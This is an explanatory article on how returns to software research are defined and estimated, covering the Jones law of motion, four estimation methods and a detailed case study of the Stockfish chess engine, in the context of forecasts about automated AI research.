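# Returns to software research in chess, Go, computer vision, SAT solving and linear programming

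## What returns to software research means, and why one is the threshold

Returns to software research measure how much more efficient programs become when people put more work into improving them. They are usually summarised by r, the number of times a program's efficiency doubles for each doubling of the research effort behind it. Economists first used the measure for whole economies, computer chips, crops and medicines. AI forecasters adopted it because AI is itself software. If AI systems came to do the research that improves AI software, every gain in efficiency would let more of these AI researchers run, and r would determine whether progress sped up or petered out. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, uses the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's nicknames for these outcomes, "foom" and "fizzle".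 In a simple model, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and peters out if r is below 1.

### Efficiency, effort and r

Software efficiency, written A, is how much less computation a program needs than an earlier one to do the same task equally well. Suppose a parcel firm plans its vans' routes each night with a program that takes eight hours. Six years later, the newest version finds equally good routes in one hour on the same computer. A has gone from 1 to 8, which is three doublings. If the firm had also bought a computer twice as fast, the job would have taken half an hour, but that last halving would have come from better hardware and would not count toward A.

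Research input, written I, is whatever one decides to count as effort. Suppose the route planner's team grew from 5 programmers to 20 over those six years, which is two doublings. Efficiency doubled three times over the same period, so r is 3/2, or 1.5. If the team had needed to grow from 5 to 80, which is four doublings, for the same gain, r would be 0.75. Researchers have measured input by counting scientists, spending, patents, paper authors and, for one chess engine, the tests its developers ran, and the choice of measure can change r considerably.

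Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, define r as the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. A team of fixed size keeps making progress, but more and more slowly. If it has done one year of work, it needs one more year to double its cumulative effort, then two more, then four. If r is 1, efficiency doubles on the same schedule. If the team instead grows by a steady percentage each year, its cumulative effort eventually grows at that percentage too, and r is then the same whether one measures it against yearly or cumulative effort.

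### The law of motion

The equation behind r comes from growth economics, the study of why economies grow over decades. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, took issue with models in which a bigger research effort brings permanently faster growth, because the history of the industrialised economies did not bear them out. He proposed a modified model. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply its central equation, which they call the Jones law of motion, to software:

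growth rate of A = theta × A^(−beta) × I^(lambda)

The growth rate is the proportional gain per year, so a program that becomes 10% more efficient every year has a constant growth rate. Theta, beta and lambda are constants that differ by field.

- Theta sets the overall pace. It absorbs the units in which one measures A and I, and it has no bearing on whether progress accelerates.
- Beta is how fast further improvements become harder to find as efficiency rises. At a beta of zero, a team's rate of progress does not depend on how good the program already is. At a beta of one, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same team can achieve, and at two it cuts that rate to a quarter.
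- Lambda is how much faster progress goes when more research input works at the same time. At a lambda of one, twice the researchers progress twice as fast. At one half they progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because people duplicate one another's work and some of it will not split into parallel parts. Economists call this stepping on toes. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves (2020) that found the effect to be fairly strong.

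The models that Jones criticised amount to setting beta to zero and lambda to one. A fixed number of researchers then produces steady exponential growth for ever.

We can derive r = lambda/beta by assuming that efficiency, A, grows by the same percentage every year. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be too. This requires A^(beta) to be proportional to I^(lambda), so A is proportional to I^(lambda/beta). Doubling I therefore multiplies A by 2^r, which is r doublings.

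In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues looked for the same pattern in individual industries, products and firms. Their main measure was research productivity, the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, which was falling everywhere they looked. Keeping up Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

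Research on chip density had high returns, even though better chips became harder to design. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", the 2017 working paper by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, puts the growth of chip density at about 35% a year and the decline in research productivity at about 6.8% a year. With lambda at one, research productivity falls by beta per cent for every one per cent that A rises, so beta is roughly 6.8 divided by 35, or 0.19, and r is about 5. Each doubling of research therefore produced around five doublings of density. For the American economy as a whole, Epoch AI quotes an r of about 0.32 from the 2020 paper. Ideas are getting harder to find whenever beta is above zero, whether r is above or below one.

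### Where the threshold comes from

Now let AI systems do all of the research, on a fixed stock of computers, c. Following Epoch AI, let A stand for the hours of human-equivalent research that a given amount of computation yields. Research input is then c multiplied by A: if the software becomes twice as efficient, the same machines do twice as much research. Putting c × A in place of I gives

growth rate of A = theta × c^(lambda) × A^(lambda − beta)

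Theta and c are constant, so how the growth rate changes with A depends on the exponent. If lambda is larger than beta, meaning r is above one, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If lambda is smaller, the growth rate falls as A rises. If they are equal, growth stays exponential at a constant rate.

The same exponent determines how doubling times change. At each point in a doubling, A is twice what it was at the matching point in the previous doubling, so its growth rate is 2^(lambda − beta) times as high. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(beta − lambda) times as long as the one before.

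Eth and Davidson reach the same result with a toy model that needs no exponents. One AI system writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the same computers can then run two systems, and four after the next doubling. The outcome depends on how many papers that doubling requires. The table below shows their two main cases and the boundary between them, with the value of r that each implies when lambda is one.

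| Growth in the work needed per doubling | Papers for the first three doublings | Months each doubling takes | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples each time | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 |
| Doubles each time | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| Grows by half each time | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 |

In the bottom row, the doubling times shrink and add up to eight months, so the model fits infinitely many doublings into that period. This is hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, and no real computer could deliver it. Eth and Davidson expect r to drop as software nears the physical limits of what fixed hardware can do, and at the limit r would have to be zero. No one knows how far off those limits are, though they see no good reason to place them only just above human ability.

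If lambda is one, an r of 0.7 gives a beta of 1.43, and each doubling takes 2^(0.43) times as long as the last, or about 35% longer. An r of 3 gives a beta of 0.33, and each doubling takes about 37% less time than the last. Eth and Davidson start both cases at one doubling a month. With an r of 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. With an r of 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three months.

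Even the slower case gives a roughly thirtyfold gain in a little under a year, so "fizzle" is a slightly misleading word for it. When r is below one, progress slows from its initial rate, but if automation begins with a large jump in the amount of research, the slowing may take a while to matter.

Lambda also affects how quickly progress speeds up or slows down. With lambda at one half, each doubling takes 16% longer than the last if r is 0.7, and 21% less time if r is 3. The ratio of lambda to beta determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply its pace changes depends on the difference between them. A published r is therefore not enough to work out the pace without lambda.

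The derivation assumes a fixed stock of computers, which makes acceleration harder to get than it would be in practice, and Epoch AI calls the set-up conservative for that reason. If the stock grows at a steady rate, the equation allows lasting exponential growth even with r below one. Efficiency then settles at a growth rate r/(1 − r) times that of the computers, or about 2.3 times at r = 0.7. The derivation also assumes that research consists only of thinking, which makes acceleration too easy. Experiments use computing power as well, and Epoch AI warns that the model overstates the case for runaway growth unless better software greatly reduces the computing power they need.

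### Which kind of efficiency counts

The threshold is one because the derivation sets research input equal to c × A, which is valid only if A measures how much research labour a given computer can supply. A different feedback loop can give a different threshold. Erdil and colleagues model an economy in which better technology raises output, output pays for more capital, and capital drives research. Growth there becomes hyperbolic once r plus alpha exceeds one, where alpha is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. If alpha is one third, the threshold for r is about 0.67.

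For software, "needs less computation" can refer to running a program or to training it. Runtime efficiency concerns the computation needed to run a finished program. Training efficiency concerns the computation a machine-learning system uses to learn from examples before anyone uses the system. Data efficiency, also called sample efficiency, concerns how many examples or practice games the system needs to learn.

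Only runtime efficiency fits the derivation, which requires I to double when A doubles. If an AI researcher needs half as much computation for each hour of work, the same computers can run twice as many researchers.

Training efficiency fits the equation only loosely, because halving the compute needed to train a model does not by itself change how many copies of it a computer can run afterwards. As Eth and Davidson point out, a developer can use the freed compute to train a larger and more capable model, so the gain can still feed back into research. But it does so by making the researchers better, and the equation has no fixed rate for converting that into a larger number of them. Some evidence suggests the distinction may matter less than it seems. In measurements by OpenAI that Eth and Davidson cite, the efficiency of image recognition doubled about every 15 months for running the systems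 (2012 to 2017) and about every 16 months for training them (2012 to 2019), though that is one task over a few years.

Data efficiency is an even less direct measure. An agent that learns a game from half as many rounds of play may use as much computation on each round, or more. Needing fewer examples frees no computing power for research unless examples were scarce.

Epoch AI applies the same caution to its own estimates. It bases its figure for image classification on training efficiency and its figure for game-playing agents on data efficiency, and says that neither matches the model exactly. Its figures for chess engines and for solvers of logic and optimisation problems use runtime computation. That is the kind of efficiency the model requires, but these programs can't put the computation they save into research. For those fields, r = 1 is a threshold only by analogy, assuming that software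 capable of research would improve along a similar curve.

Researchers study narrow fields like these because the records go back years or decades and the tasks stay fixed, so they can test old and new programs on the same problems. Erdil and colleagues published central estimates ranging from about 0.8 for chess to about 3.5 for SAT solvers, some below the threshold of one and some above it. The estimates depend partly on the method used.

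## How a record of progress becomes an estimate

A record of software progress gives the efficiency of programs at certain dates and the effort people put in between those dates. Erdil and colleagues compare four ways of estimating r from such a record: dividing one growth rate by the other, running a linear regression on logarithms, fitting the law of motion with random noise, and updating a rough prior on whatever data exist. Which of these a researcher can use depends mostly on how often someone measured efficiency.

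All four start from the law of motion, and its solution shows what each can recover. Multiplying both sides of the law by A^(beta) turns the left side into the rate at which A^(beta)/beta changes. Adding up over the time from t1 to t2 then gives

A(t2)^(beta) − A(t1)^(beta) = beta × theta × ∫ I^(lambda) dt

Research effort therefore accumulates in A^(beta). If beta and lambda are both one, a year of one researcher's work always adds the same absolute amount to A, so work that takes a program from 1 to 2 would later take it from 100 to 101. Each pair of successive efficiency measurements gives one equation. The law has three unknown constants, so an exact solution needs three pairs, or four measurements. Random noise means more are needed.

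### Dividing the growth rates

The growth-rate ratio is the yearly growth of efficiency divided by the yearly growth of research input. It needs only two averages, so researchers can calculate it for almost any field. For example, total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. In the United States it grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while the research input that Bloom and colleagues measured grew by 5.15% a year, which gives a ratio of 0.27.

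The ratio equals r if both series grow exponentially and the field has settled into that pattern. A team of constant size shows what happens otherwise. The integral in the solved equation is then I^(lambda) multiplied by the elapsed time t, so

A(t) = (A(0)^(beta) + beta × theta × I^(lambda) × t)^(1/beta)

When research input is constant, efficiency keeps rising, eventually in proportion to time raised to the power 1/beta. Suppose beta and lambda are both 1 and efficiency doubles in the first year. It reaches 2 after one year, 4 after three years and 8 after seven. Because input has not grown, the ratio of efficiency growth to input growth is infinite, although r is 1.

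The problem can remain even when input is growing. If input grows exponentially, A^(beta) is the sum of an exponential term and a constant that depends on the starting point. A grows at r times the rate of input only once the exponential term is much larger than the constant. The constant is zero only if efficiency was already growing at exactly r times the rate of input when the record began. The table below gives the ratio a researcher would calculate if the true r, beta and lambda were all 1 and input grew at a continuous rate of 20% a year.

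| Years of data | Ratio if efficiency starts out growing 60% a year | 20% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.82 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.14 | 1 | 0.91 |

A record that begins during an early period of fast, easy gains gives too high a ratio, and the error shrinks slowly. For the chess engine Stockfish, the ratio is almost three times the value that Erdil and colleagues get by fitting the law.

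Erdil and colleagues also describe a correction that replaces yearly input with the effort accumulated since some much earlier date. In the example of the constant team, efficiency goes from 8 to 16 between year 7 and year 15, while accumulated effort goes from 7 to 15 team-years, or 1.1 doublings. The estimate of r is then 0.91, close to the true value. The correction requires a value for lambda, and it works only if efficiency at the early date was negligible compared with later efficiency and the same law has held ever since. Erdil and colleagues think few fields meet these conditions. The plain ratio is also safer when input keeps rising and lambda is large, because the latest and largest inputs then dominate the accumulated total.

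Bloom and colleagues got their r of 0.32 for the American economy with the shortcut used earlier for chip density. They set lambda to one and compared the fall in research productivity with the rise in A, which gave a beta of about 3.1. This method doesn't assume steady growth, but growth rates over short periods are noisy, so they had to average over decades, which introduces a small bias. Erdil and colleagues estimate the bias at a few per cent here, but advise against the method because anyone with enough data to use it can solve the exact equation instead.

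### Regression on logarithms

Taking logarithms of the law of motion turns it into a straight-line relationship:

log(growth rate of A) = log(theta) − beta × log(A) + lambda × log(I)

A researcher divides the record into intervals and calculates the average growth rate, the starting efficiency and the average input for each. Ordinary linear regression then estimates beta and lambda. This takes many more measurements than calculating the ratio does, but it can in principle recover the two exponents separately, and it works even when growth is not steady.

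The method fails if efficiency stays flat or falls during any interval, because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. American productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, so Erdil and colleagues could not use the regression on it. Lengthening the intervals until efficiency rises in each one creates another problem, because the formula wrongly treats input as roughly constant over a long interval.

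A more serious difficulty arises when efficiency and input rise together. Suppose efficiency doubles steadily every two years and input every three. The ratio of their growth rates gives an r of 1.5. A lambda of 1 with a beta of 0.67 fits this record exactly, but so does a lambda of 0.5 with a beta of 0.33, or a lambda of 2 with a beta of 1.33. Setting both to zero also fits, which would mean that efficiency grows at a fixed rate regardless of input. Estimating lambda and beta separately requires periods when the two series diverge, such as a year in which input doubled but efficiency barely changed.

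Real series are never perfectly regular, and Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb for how much information they contain. If the correlation between log A and log I is ρ, the effective sample size for estimating beta and lambda separately falls by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). A correlation of 0.5 reduces it by a quarter, and a correlation of 0.9 by about four fifths. In the American productivity data, the correlation is 0.974, so the factor is about 19 and 66 yearly data points have an effective sample size of about 3.

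The ratio of lambda to beta, r, depends much less on the assumed lambda than beta does, provided that input has some effect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper on the consequences of rapid AI progress, assumes a lambda of 3/4 instead of one, to allow for stepping on toes. This lowers the estimate of beta from about 3.1 to 2.4. The implied r is 0.31, practically the same as before.

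### Fitting the law with noise

Maximum likelihood estimation accounts for the randomness of discovery. Erdil and colleagues assume that A^(beta) rises on average by the amount given by the solved equation, with random variation around it. For any trial values of beta, lambda and the other constants, they calculate how probable each observed step in efficiency would have been, given the previous level and the input in between. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole record, and the estimate is the set of values that maximizes that likelihood. They call this the best method if the data are plentiful and the model of the noise is right.

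Software progress often comes in jumps, which a bell curve makes almost impossible, so Erdil and colleagues model the noise for Stockfish with a family of distributions that allows occasional large gains. They also have to decide how luck scales with effort. With bell-curve noise, doubling the effective amount of research doubles the variance of progress if each unit of research has its own independent luck, and quadruples it if all research done at the same moment shares the same luck. They report that this choice substantially changes their estimates of lambda, beta and r.

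Bootstrapping measures how uncertain an estimate is by refitting the model on resampled or simulated data, here 100 times. For American productivity, the best fit has a beta of 5.4 and a lambda of 1.3, with standard errors of 2.5 and 0.8. The estimate of r is about 0.25, but its standard error across all 100 fits is 17.4, because r is lambda divided by beta and becomes very large when beta is near zero. In six of the fits lambda was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. Without those six fits, the standard error of r is 0.056.

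The precise-looking estimate depends on assuming that research input speeds up productivity growth. The data alone hardly support this assumption, because a model in which researchers make no difference (lambda = 0) fits almost as well. A test of that model gives a p-value of 0.13. Erdil and colleagues could run this test only because they had 66 data points. They conclude that anyone who believes the American estimate must have independent reasons to think research drives productivity.

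### One average growth rate and a prior

In most software fields, the record of output is a single number, such as a doubling time averaged over a decade. One number cannot determine theta, beta, lambda and the size of the noise, so Erdil and colleagues start with a prior probability distribution over these unknowns. For each combination of values, they calculate how probable the observed efficiency gain would have been, given the input series, and reweight the combination accordingly. They report the median of the reweighted distribution, called the posterior, and the range containing its middle 90%.

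The priors for beta and lambda are independent half-Cauchy distributions with a scale of one. These cover only positive numbers and have a very long upper tail, with a median of 1 and a middle 90% from 0.078 to 12.7. Because r is the ratio of the two variables, r and 1/r have the same prior distribution, so half of the prior for r lies above one. Its middle 90% runs from 0.027 to 37.5, more than a thousandfold range.

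Theta needs more care, because its size depends on the units of A, I and time. Erdil and colleagues set efficiency and input to 1 at the start of the record. They then choose a time scale, which determines how fast efficiency grows at first under the prior. They choose it so that efficiency typically starts out growing at r times the rate of input, because they see joint exponential growth in many fields.

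Suppose input grows by 10% a year. The typical starting pace is then 20% a year for a combination with an r of 2, and 5% a year for one with an r of 0.5. If efficiency grew by 20% a year, the first combination fits easily, while the second fits only with an unusually large theta or a lucky run. One data point therefore moves the estimate of r towards the growth-rate ratio, though the prior still affects the result.

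The estimate is sensitive to this choice of time scale. If the prior had treated 50% a year as typical for every value of r, the same 20% would have looked slow. Such slowness tends to lower the estimate of r, because the update attributes part of it to diminishing returns.

If the law of motion and the measurements are sound, a posterior of this kind can show that extreme values are implausible. For image classification, the 90% range for r narrows to between 0.82 and 2.42, which makes an r of 0.1 or 20 unlikely but leaves values on both sides of one. The method cannot test the law of motion, because a flexible model can always fit a single point. Nor can it test whether research input matters, because the prior allows only positive values of lambda. The range also leaves out any error in the growth rate or the author count, which the calculation takes as given. Epoch AI still prefers the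 method to the bare ratio, which depends on the same law and comes with no measure of uncertainty.

The separate exponents remain very uncertain. For image classification, the 90% range for lambda is 0.29 to 6.0. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) applied the same procedure to image recognition, language models and reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. They note that published estimates put lambda above one, which would mean that doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. They consider this unrealistic, attribute it partly to the shortage of data, and hope that r itself is more reliable.

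That uncertainty matters to forecasts of pace, which need lambda as well as r. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, average the exponents from Ho and Whitfill's three fields, which gives a lambda of 1.40 and a beta of 1.01. Starting from an efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, they calculate that fully automated research would become ten times faster in about 17 months. If lambda were 0.5, which is well inside the range for image classification, and r stayed the same, beta would be 0.36 and the calculation would give about 44 months.

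### Which effort to count

All four methods assume that someone has measured the right input. Only the growth of the input matters for r, since theta absorbs its level. A count can therefore miss half the researchers every year without affecting r, but, as Chan and colleagues point out, it gives the wrong r if it misses a group growing faster or slower than the rest.

For chess, a narrow measure would count the people working on the leading engines, and a broad one would count everyone in the world researching game-playing programs. Narrow counts of a new field often grow much faster because they start from almost nothing, and faster input growth lowers the estimate of r. But a narrow count also leaves out ideas from outside the group it counts. Ho and Whitfill give the example of the residual connection, which lets signals skip layers of a neural network. Language models use it, but it owes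 much to computer vision research. Adding all vision papers to the count for language models would include many that contributed nothing to them.

For fields other than chess, Erdil and colleagues count authors whose papers have particular subject labels in the OpenAlex database. An image-classification paper must have the labels for both computer vision and deep learning, while a paper on SAT solving needs only the label for the satisfiability problem. They acknowledge that their results are sensitive to such choices and that they have too little data to make them in a principled way.

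Other measures also have problems. Doubling the money spent on research may not double the research, because wages rise and the extra people may be less productive. The number of patents depends on patent law as well as on invention. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light among their cases, but they could not construct a research series that covered the better generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that had all contributed to the fall.

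Computing power is also an input, since much software research consists of running experiments. Suppose a field's efficiency grows by 30% a year, its researchers by 10% and its research compute by 40%. The ratio of efficiency growth to input growth is 3 if only researchers are counted and 0.75 if only computing is counted. A common compromise weights each input by its share of spending. If two thirds of spending goes to computing, the combined input grows by 30% a year and the ratio is 1. Few outsiders know the shares. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the split of AI companies' research budgets among people, data and computing as one of the biggest unknowns.

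Weighting by spending also assumes that people and computing can replace each other to some extent. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses yearly data on AI companies to estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two. A value well above one means that either input can easily replace the other. Zero means that research needs them in fixed proportions, so research input can grow only as fast as the scarcer of the two. The estimate was 2.58 when computing power was counted directly, but −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, when it was counted by the number of experiments it could run at the scale of the largest current models.

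Erdil and colleagues think we usually can't tell from the data which input best explains the progress, because often no candidate fits significantly better than a model in which input has no effect.

### Turning progress into one number

Efficiency is hard to measure because an improvement rarely saves the same fraction of computation on every task. For example, a simple method of sorting a list of n items takes about n² steps, and a better one takes about n × log2(n). The better method is about 100 times faster on a thousand items and about 50,000 times faster on a million. The same discovery therefore counts as 6.6 doublings of efficiency or 15.6, depending on the length of the list, and the estimate of r would differ by the same factor of more than two. Researchers can fix one task and one standard of performance, which makes the result depend on the task, or average over many tasks with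 a statistical model, which makes it depend on the model.

Economists have the same trouble with productivity, which they infer by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital from output. Erdil and colleagues cite two estimates of China's productivity growth after 1978, one of 3.6% a year and one close to zero. The estimates differ largely because they use different figures for output.

The estimate of r also depends on the scale used to record progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that the technology level A in the law of motion has no natural units. Recording the square of A instead of A would count every doubling as two, halve beta and double r. An r measured against a chess rating or a test score is therefore not comparable with one measured against computation saved. Erdil and colleagues suggest using the scale on which exponentially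 growing input eventually produces exponentially growing output. For chess engines, that means converting rating points into the multiple of computing time that would produce the same gain.

### Effort that follows progress

The law of motion treats research input as a cause of progress, but progress also attracts students, companies and funders to a field. Economists call an input endogenous when it is affected by the outcome or by something else that drives the outcome. When progress attracts people, high input coincides with fast progress even if the extra people contribute little, so the estimate of lambda is too high. If an organisation instead hires more people whenever progress stalls, high input coincides with slow progress and the estimate is too low.

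The growth-rate ratio is just as vulnerable when funding responds to progress. Suppose funders raise a field's budget by 1% for every 2% gain in efficiency. Efficiency will grow twice as fast as input, so the ratio will be 2 whatever the true r is, even if the extra money achieves nothing. A gradual slowdown or speed-up in progress would reveal the discrepancy, but a single average growth rate doesn't show such changes.

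The standard remedy is an instrument, a variable that affects progress only through its effect on research input. A donation of test machines to a chess project might work as one, if the donor's reasons were unrelated to how promising chess programming looked. Erdil and colleagues searched for an instrument for their chess data but found none with both enough data and good reason to believe it affected progress only through input. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge the same bias in their figures for AI companies, whose research budgets depend partly on how well their models are doing.

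## Chess: a continuous record of one engine

Stockfish is a free, open-source chess engine that volunteers develop in public. Its developers measure their changes carefully, so it has a far more detailed record of progress than most software. Erdil and colleagues had about 255 measurements of its playing strength, starting in 2013, and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. These data were enough to fit the law of motion by maximum likelihood. Epoch AI gives the resulting r of about 0.83 more weight than its estimates for other software.

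### Turning rating points into computation

Chess engines, like human players, have Elo ratings. A player with a rating 100 points above an opponent's can expect to score about 64%, counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 200 points raises that to about 76%. A rating does not measure efficiency directly, so Erdil and colleagues relied on the fact that an engine plays better when it has more time to think. If a new version is 99 points stronger than the old one, and the old one would also gain 99 points from twice the thinking time, then the new version has doubled the engine's efficiency. Their formula is

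efficiency multiplier = exp(Elo gain / 142.987)

which makes each doubling worth 142.987 × ln 2, or about 99 points.

The constant agrees with a measurement by the Stockfish developers. *Useful data*, a page of test results on the project's wiki, reports a gain of 1.43 points for each 1% increase in speed, in games where each side has 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. A 1% speedup raises the natural logarithm of speed by about 0.01, so each unit increase in the logarithm is worth about 143 points. The developers recommend this linear rule only for speedups below about 5%, but Erdil and colleagues apply it to gains that accumulated over a decade.

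### The neural network of 2020

A chess engine searches ahead through possible moves and evaluates the positions it reaches. Until August 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions with rules its programmers had written and tuned by hand. The developers then added NNUE, a small neural network that had learned to score positions from examples. It runs on an ordinary processor, and it is fast because a move changes only a few of its inputs, so the engine can update the previous score instead of calculating a new one. When the developers switched off this shortcut in a 2023 version, the engine searched 46% fewer positions per second and lost about 68 Elo points.

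Chess Programming Wiki's *Stockfish NNUE* (2020) describes a chart of the project's regression tests, which are matches of 40,000 games, and reports a sharp rise in playing strength when the engine adopted the network. Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, was 174 points stronger than Stockfish 11 in a tournament at five seconds per side. The four releases before it had gained an average of 58 points each. The improvement was smaller in slower games. Computer Chess Index (2026), a site that rates engines, puts it at 168 points at its shortest time limit and 90 at its longest.

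To allow for a jump this large, Erdil and colleagues modelled the noise with stable distributions, a family that includes the bell curve but also allows much more frequent extreme values. They chose the greatest possible skew, which allows sudden large gains but not sudden large losses. Even so, jumps like the one in 2020 were uncommon in histories simulated from the fitted model.

### The fitted values

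The table below gives the fit by Erdil and colleagues, with bootstrapped standard errors.

| Constant | Best fit | Standard error | What the value implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| beta | 0.476 | 0.066 | Each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 28%, for the same number of tests |
| lambda | 0.392 | 0.079 | Twice as many tests per day speeds up progress by 31% |
| r | 0.825 | 0.15 | Each doubling of tests eventually brings 0.825 doublings of efficiency |

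The best estimate of the returns to research is a little more than one standard error below one, so the data do not rule out a value above one. Epoch AI calls this estimate weak evidence against runaway progress, assuming AI research resembles research on chess engines.

Unlike the American productivity data, the chess data contain some evidence that research input matters. The number of tests rose and fell while efficiency kept climbing, and this weaker correlation made it possible to estimate beta and lambda separately. If the number of tests had no effect on progress (lambda = 0), a fit that favoured an effect this strongly would occur only about once in 250 tries (p ≈ 0.004).

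Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to the first 80% of the data and checked how well it predicted the rest. It gave the remaining data about 16 times the probability that a model without research input did (a difference of 2.79 nats). They chose the 80% cutoff so that the 2020 jump would fall in the first part. With an earlier cutoff, both models would have given large jumps a very low probability, and the comparison would have depended mainly on which one happened to allow for a jump. They describe the evidence as weaker than they would like, and think extra controls or a different specification could overturn the result.

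Efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so the growth-rate ratio for the same data is about 2.4. The fitted exponents imply that growth had not yet reached the steady rate at which this ratio equals r. At 55% a year, increasing difficulty lowers the growth rate by 0.476 × 55, or about 26% of its value each year, while the rising number of tests raises it by 0.392 × 23, or about 9%. The growth rate should therefore fall by about 17% a year in relative terms at first, and eventually settle at 0.825 × 23, or about 19%. If the fit is right, progress over this period was unusually fast.

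The 2020 jump probably widened the gap between the two estimates, because it counts in full toward the average of 55%, while the fitted model can attribute part of it to luck.

With an r of 0.825, progress would slow only gradually. If AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of computers, with the beta and lambda of Stockfish, each doubling would take 2^(0.476 − 0.392) times as long as the one before, or about 6% longer. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, would take about 13 times as long as the first doubling, compared with 10 times at a constant pace. In Eth and Davidson's slowing case, which has an r of 0.7 and a lambda of one, ten doublings would take more than 50 times as long as the first. The slowdown is milder in chess mostly because its beta and lambda are both small and close together.

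### What a doubling of computation is worth

The estimate of r is close enough to one that the assumed conversion between rating points and computation can determine whether it falls above or below one. If doubling an engine's computation adds 70 points instead of 99, the same ratings contain about 1.4 times as many doublings of efficiency. The fitted beta falls by that factor and lambda stays the same, so r rises from 0.825 to about 1.17. The standard error grows in proportion, to about 0.21. In general, r for this record is about 82 divided by the number of points that a doubling of computation adds.

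Chess programmers have a rule of thumb that doubling an engine's computing power adds 70 rating points. It comes up in the comments on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, a 2021 post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. One commenter put the gain per doubling at about 300 points for an engine with very little computing power and about 30 points ten doublings later, with 70 in the range where engines usually run. Another thought even 70 was on the high side.

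At 70 points per doubling of efficiency, each doubling would take about 4% less time than the last, instead of 6% more. Ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain, would take 8.5 times as long as the first doubling, instead of 13 times. The conversion from points to doublings therefore determines whether progress would eventually accelerate without limit, but the first thousandfold gain would look broadly similar either way.

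The Stockfish developers' tests give a wide range of values. The table below converts several of them, from *Useful data*, into points per doubling and shows the r that each would imply if it held for the whole record.

| Test | Time per side | Elo points per doubling | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small speedups (2.10 points per 1%) | 10 s + 0.1 s per move | 146 | 0.56 |
| Small speedups (1.43 points per 1%) | 60 s + 0.6 s per move | 99 | 0.83 |
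| A 2023 version slowed by 46% | 60 s + 0.6 s per move | 76 | 1.07 |
| Eight times the thinking time | 60 s + 0.6 s per move | 73 | 1.13 |
| Stockfish 14 given enough time to match Stockfish 17 | 60 s + 0.6 s per move | 41 | 2.0 |

The top row is a poor match for the record because it uses the shorter time limit, while the regression tests that track Stockfish's strength used the longer one in 2020. The other rows all use the longer limit, but they still differ by more than a factor of two.

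Part of the disagreement comes from diminishing returns. An engine that already plays very well has fewer mistakes left to correct, so it gains less from extra time. In games of five seconds per side, Stockfish 7 gained 38 points from 20% more time, while Stockfish 15 gained only 25. A forum thread, *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, reports that the engine Komodo gained 107 points from a doubling when it had half a second per move and 81 points when it had two seconds. For Gaviota, a weaker engine, the gain from a doubling levelled off at around 125 points.

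Elo differences also depend on the starting positions. At 60 seconds per side, Stockfish 17 was 164 points stronger than Stockfish 14 with one standard set of openings and 72 points stronger with another. Strong engines draw most of their games from balanced positions, and draws narrow the measured gap between engines. The developers therefore prefer a measure based on pairs of games, in which the two engines play the same opening once with each colour. On that measure, the lead was 221 points with one set and 205 with the other.

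They also report how much extra time the older engine needs for an even match, a measure that does not depend on the rating scale. Stockfish 14 needed about 16 times as long as Stockfish 17 at 60 seconds per side. Applying the formula of Erdil and colleagues to the 164-point lead gives a factor of only 3.1. Efficiency therefore doubled about four times between these versions, whereas the formula gives 1.7 doublings.

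The r of 2.0 in the bottom row is still not a credible estimate for the whole record, because earlier versions gained far more than 41 points from each doubling of computation. A better conversion would vary by year, with a rating point representing more computation in 2023 than in 2013. Recent progress would then look faster relative to early progress, and a fit would probably give a smaller beta and a larger r.

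### What Fishtest counts

Stockfish's volunteers test each other's ideas on a platform called Fishtest. When a developer submits a change, computers lent by volunteers play the changed engine against the current one. Erdil and colleagues use the number of completed tests per day as their measure of research input.

According to *Useful data*, a change that makes the engine 0.24% faster, worth about half an Elo point, has an even chance of passing the tests in short games. In longer games, an even chance requires a 0.70% speedup, worth one point. Detecting differences this small takes a great many games, so the project depends on donated machines. The Stockfish team wrote in its release notes for version 16 that Fishtest could use tens of thousands of processor cores, and the notes for Stockfish 19 include a request for readers to donate hours or days of computing time.

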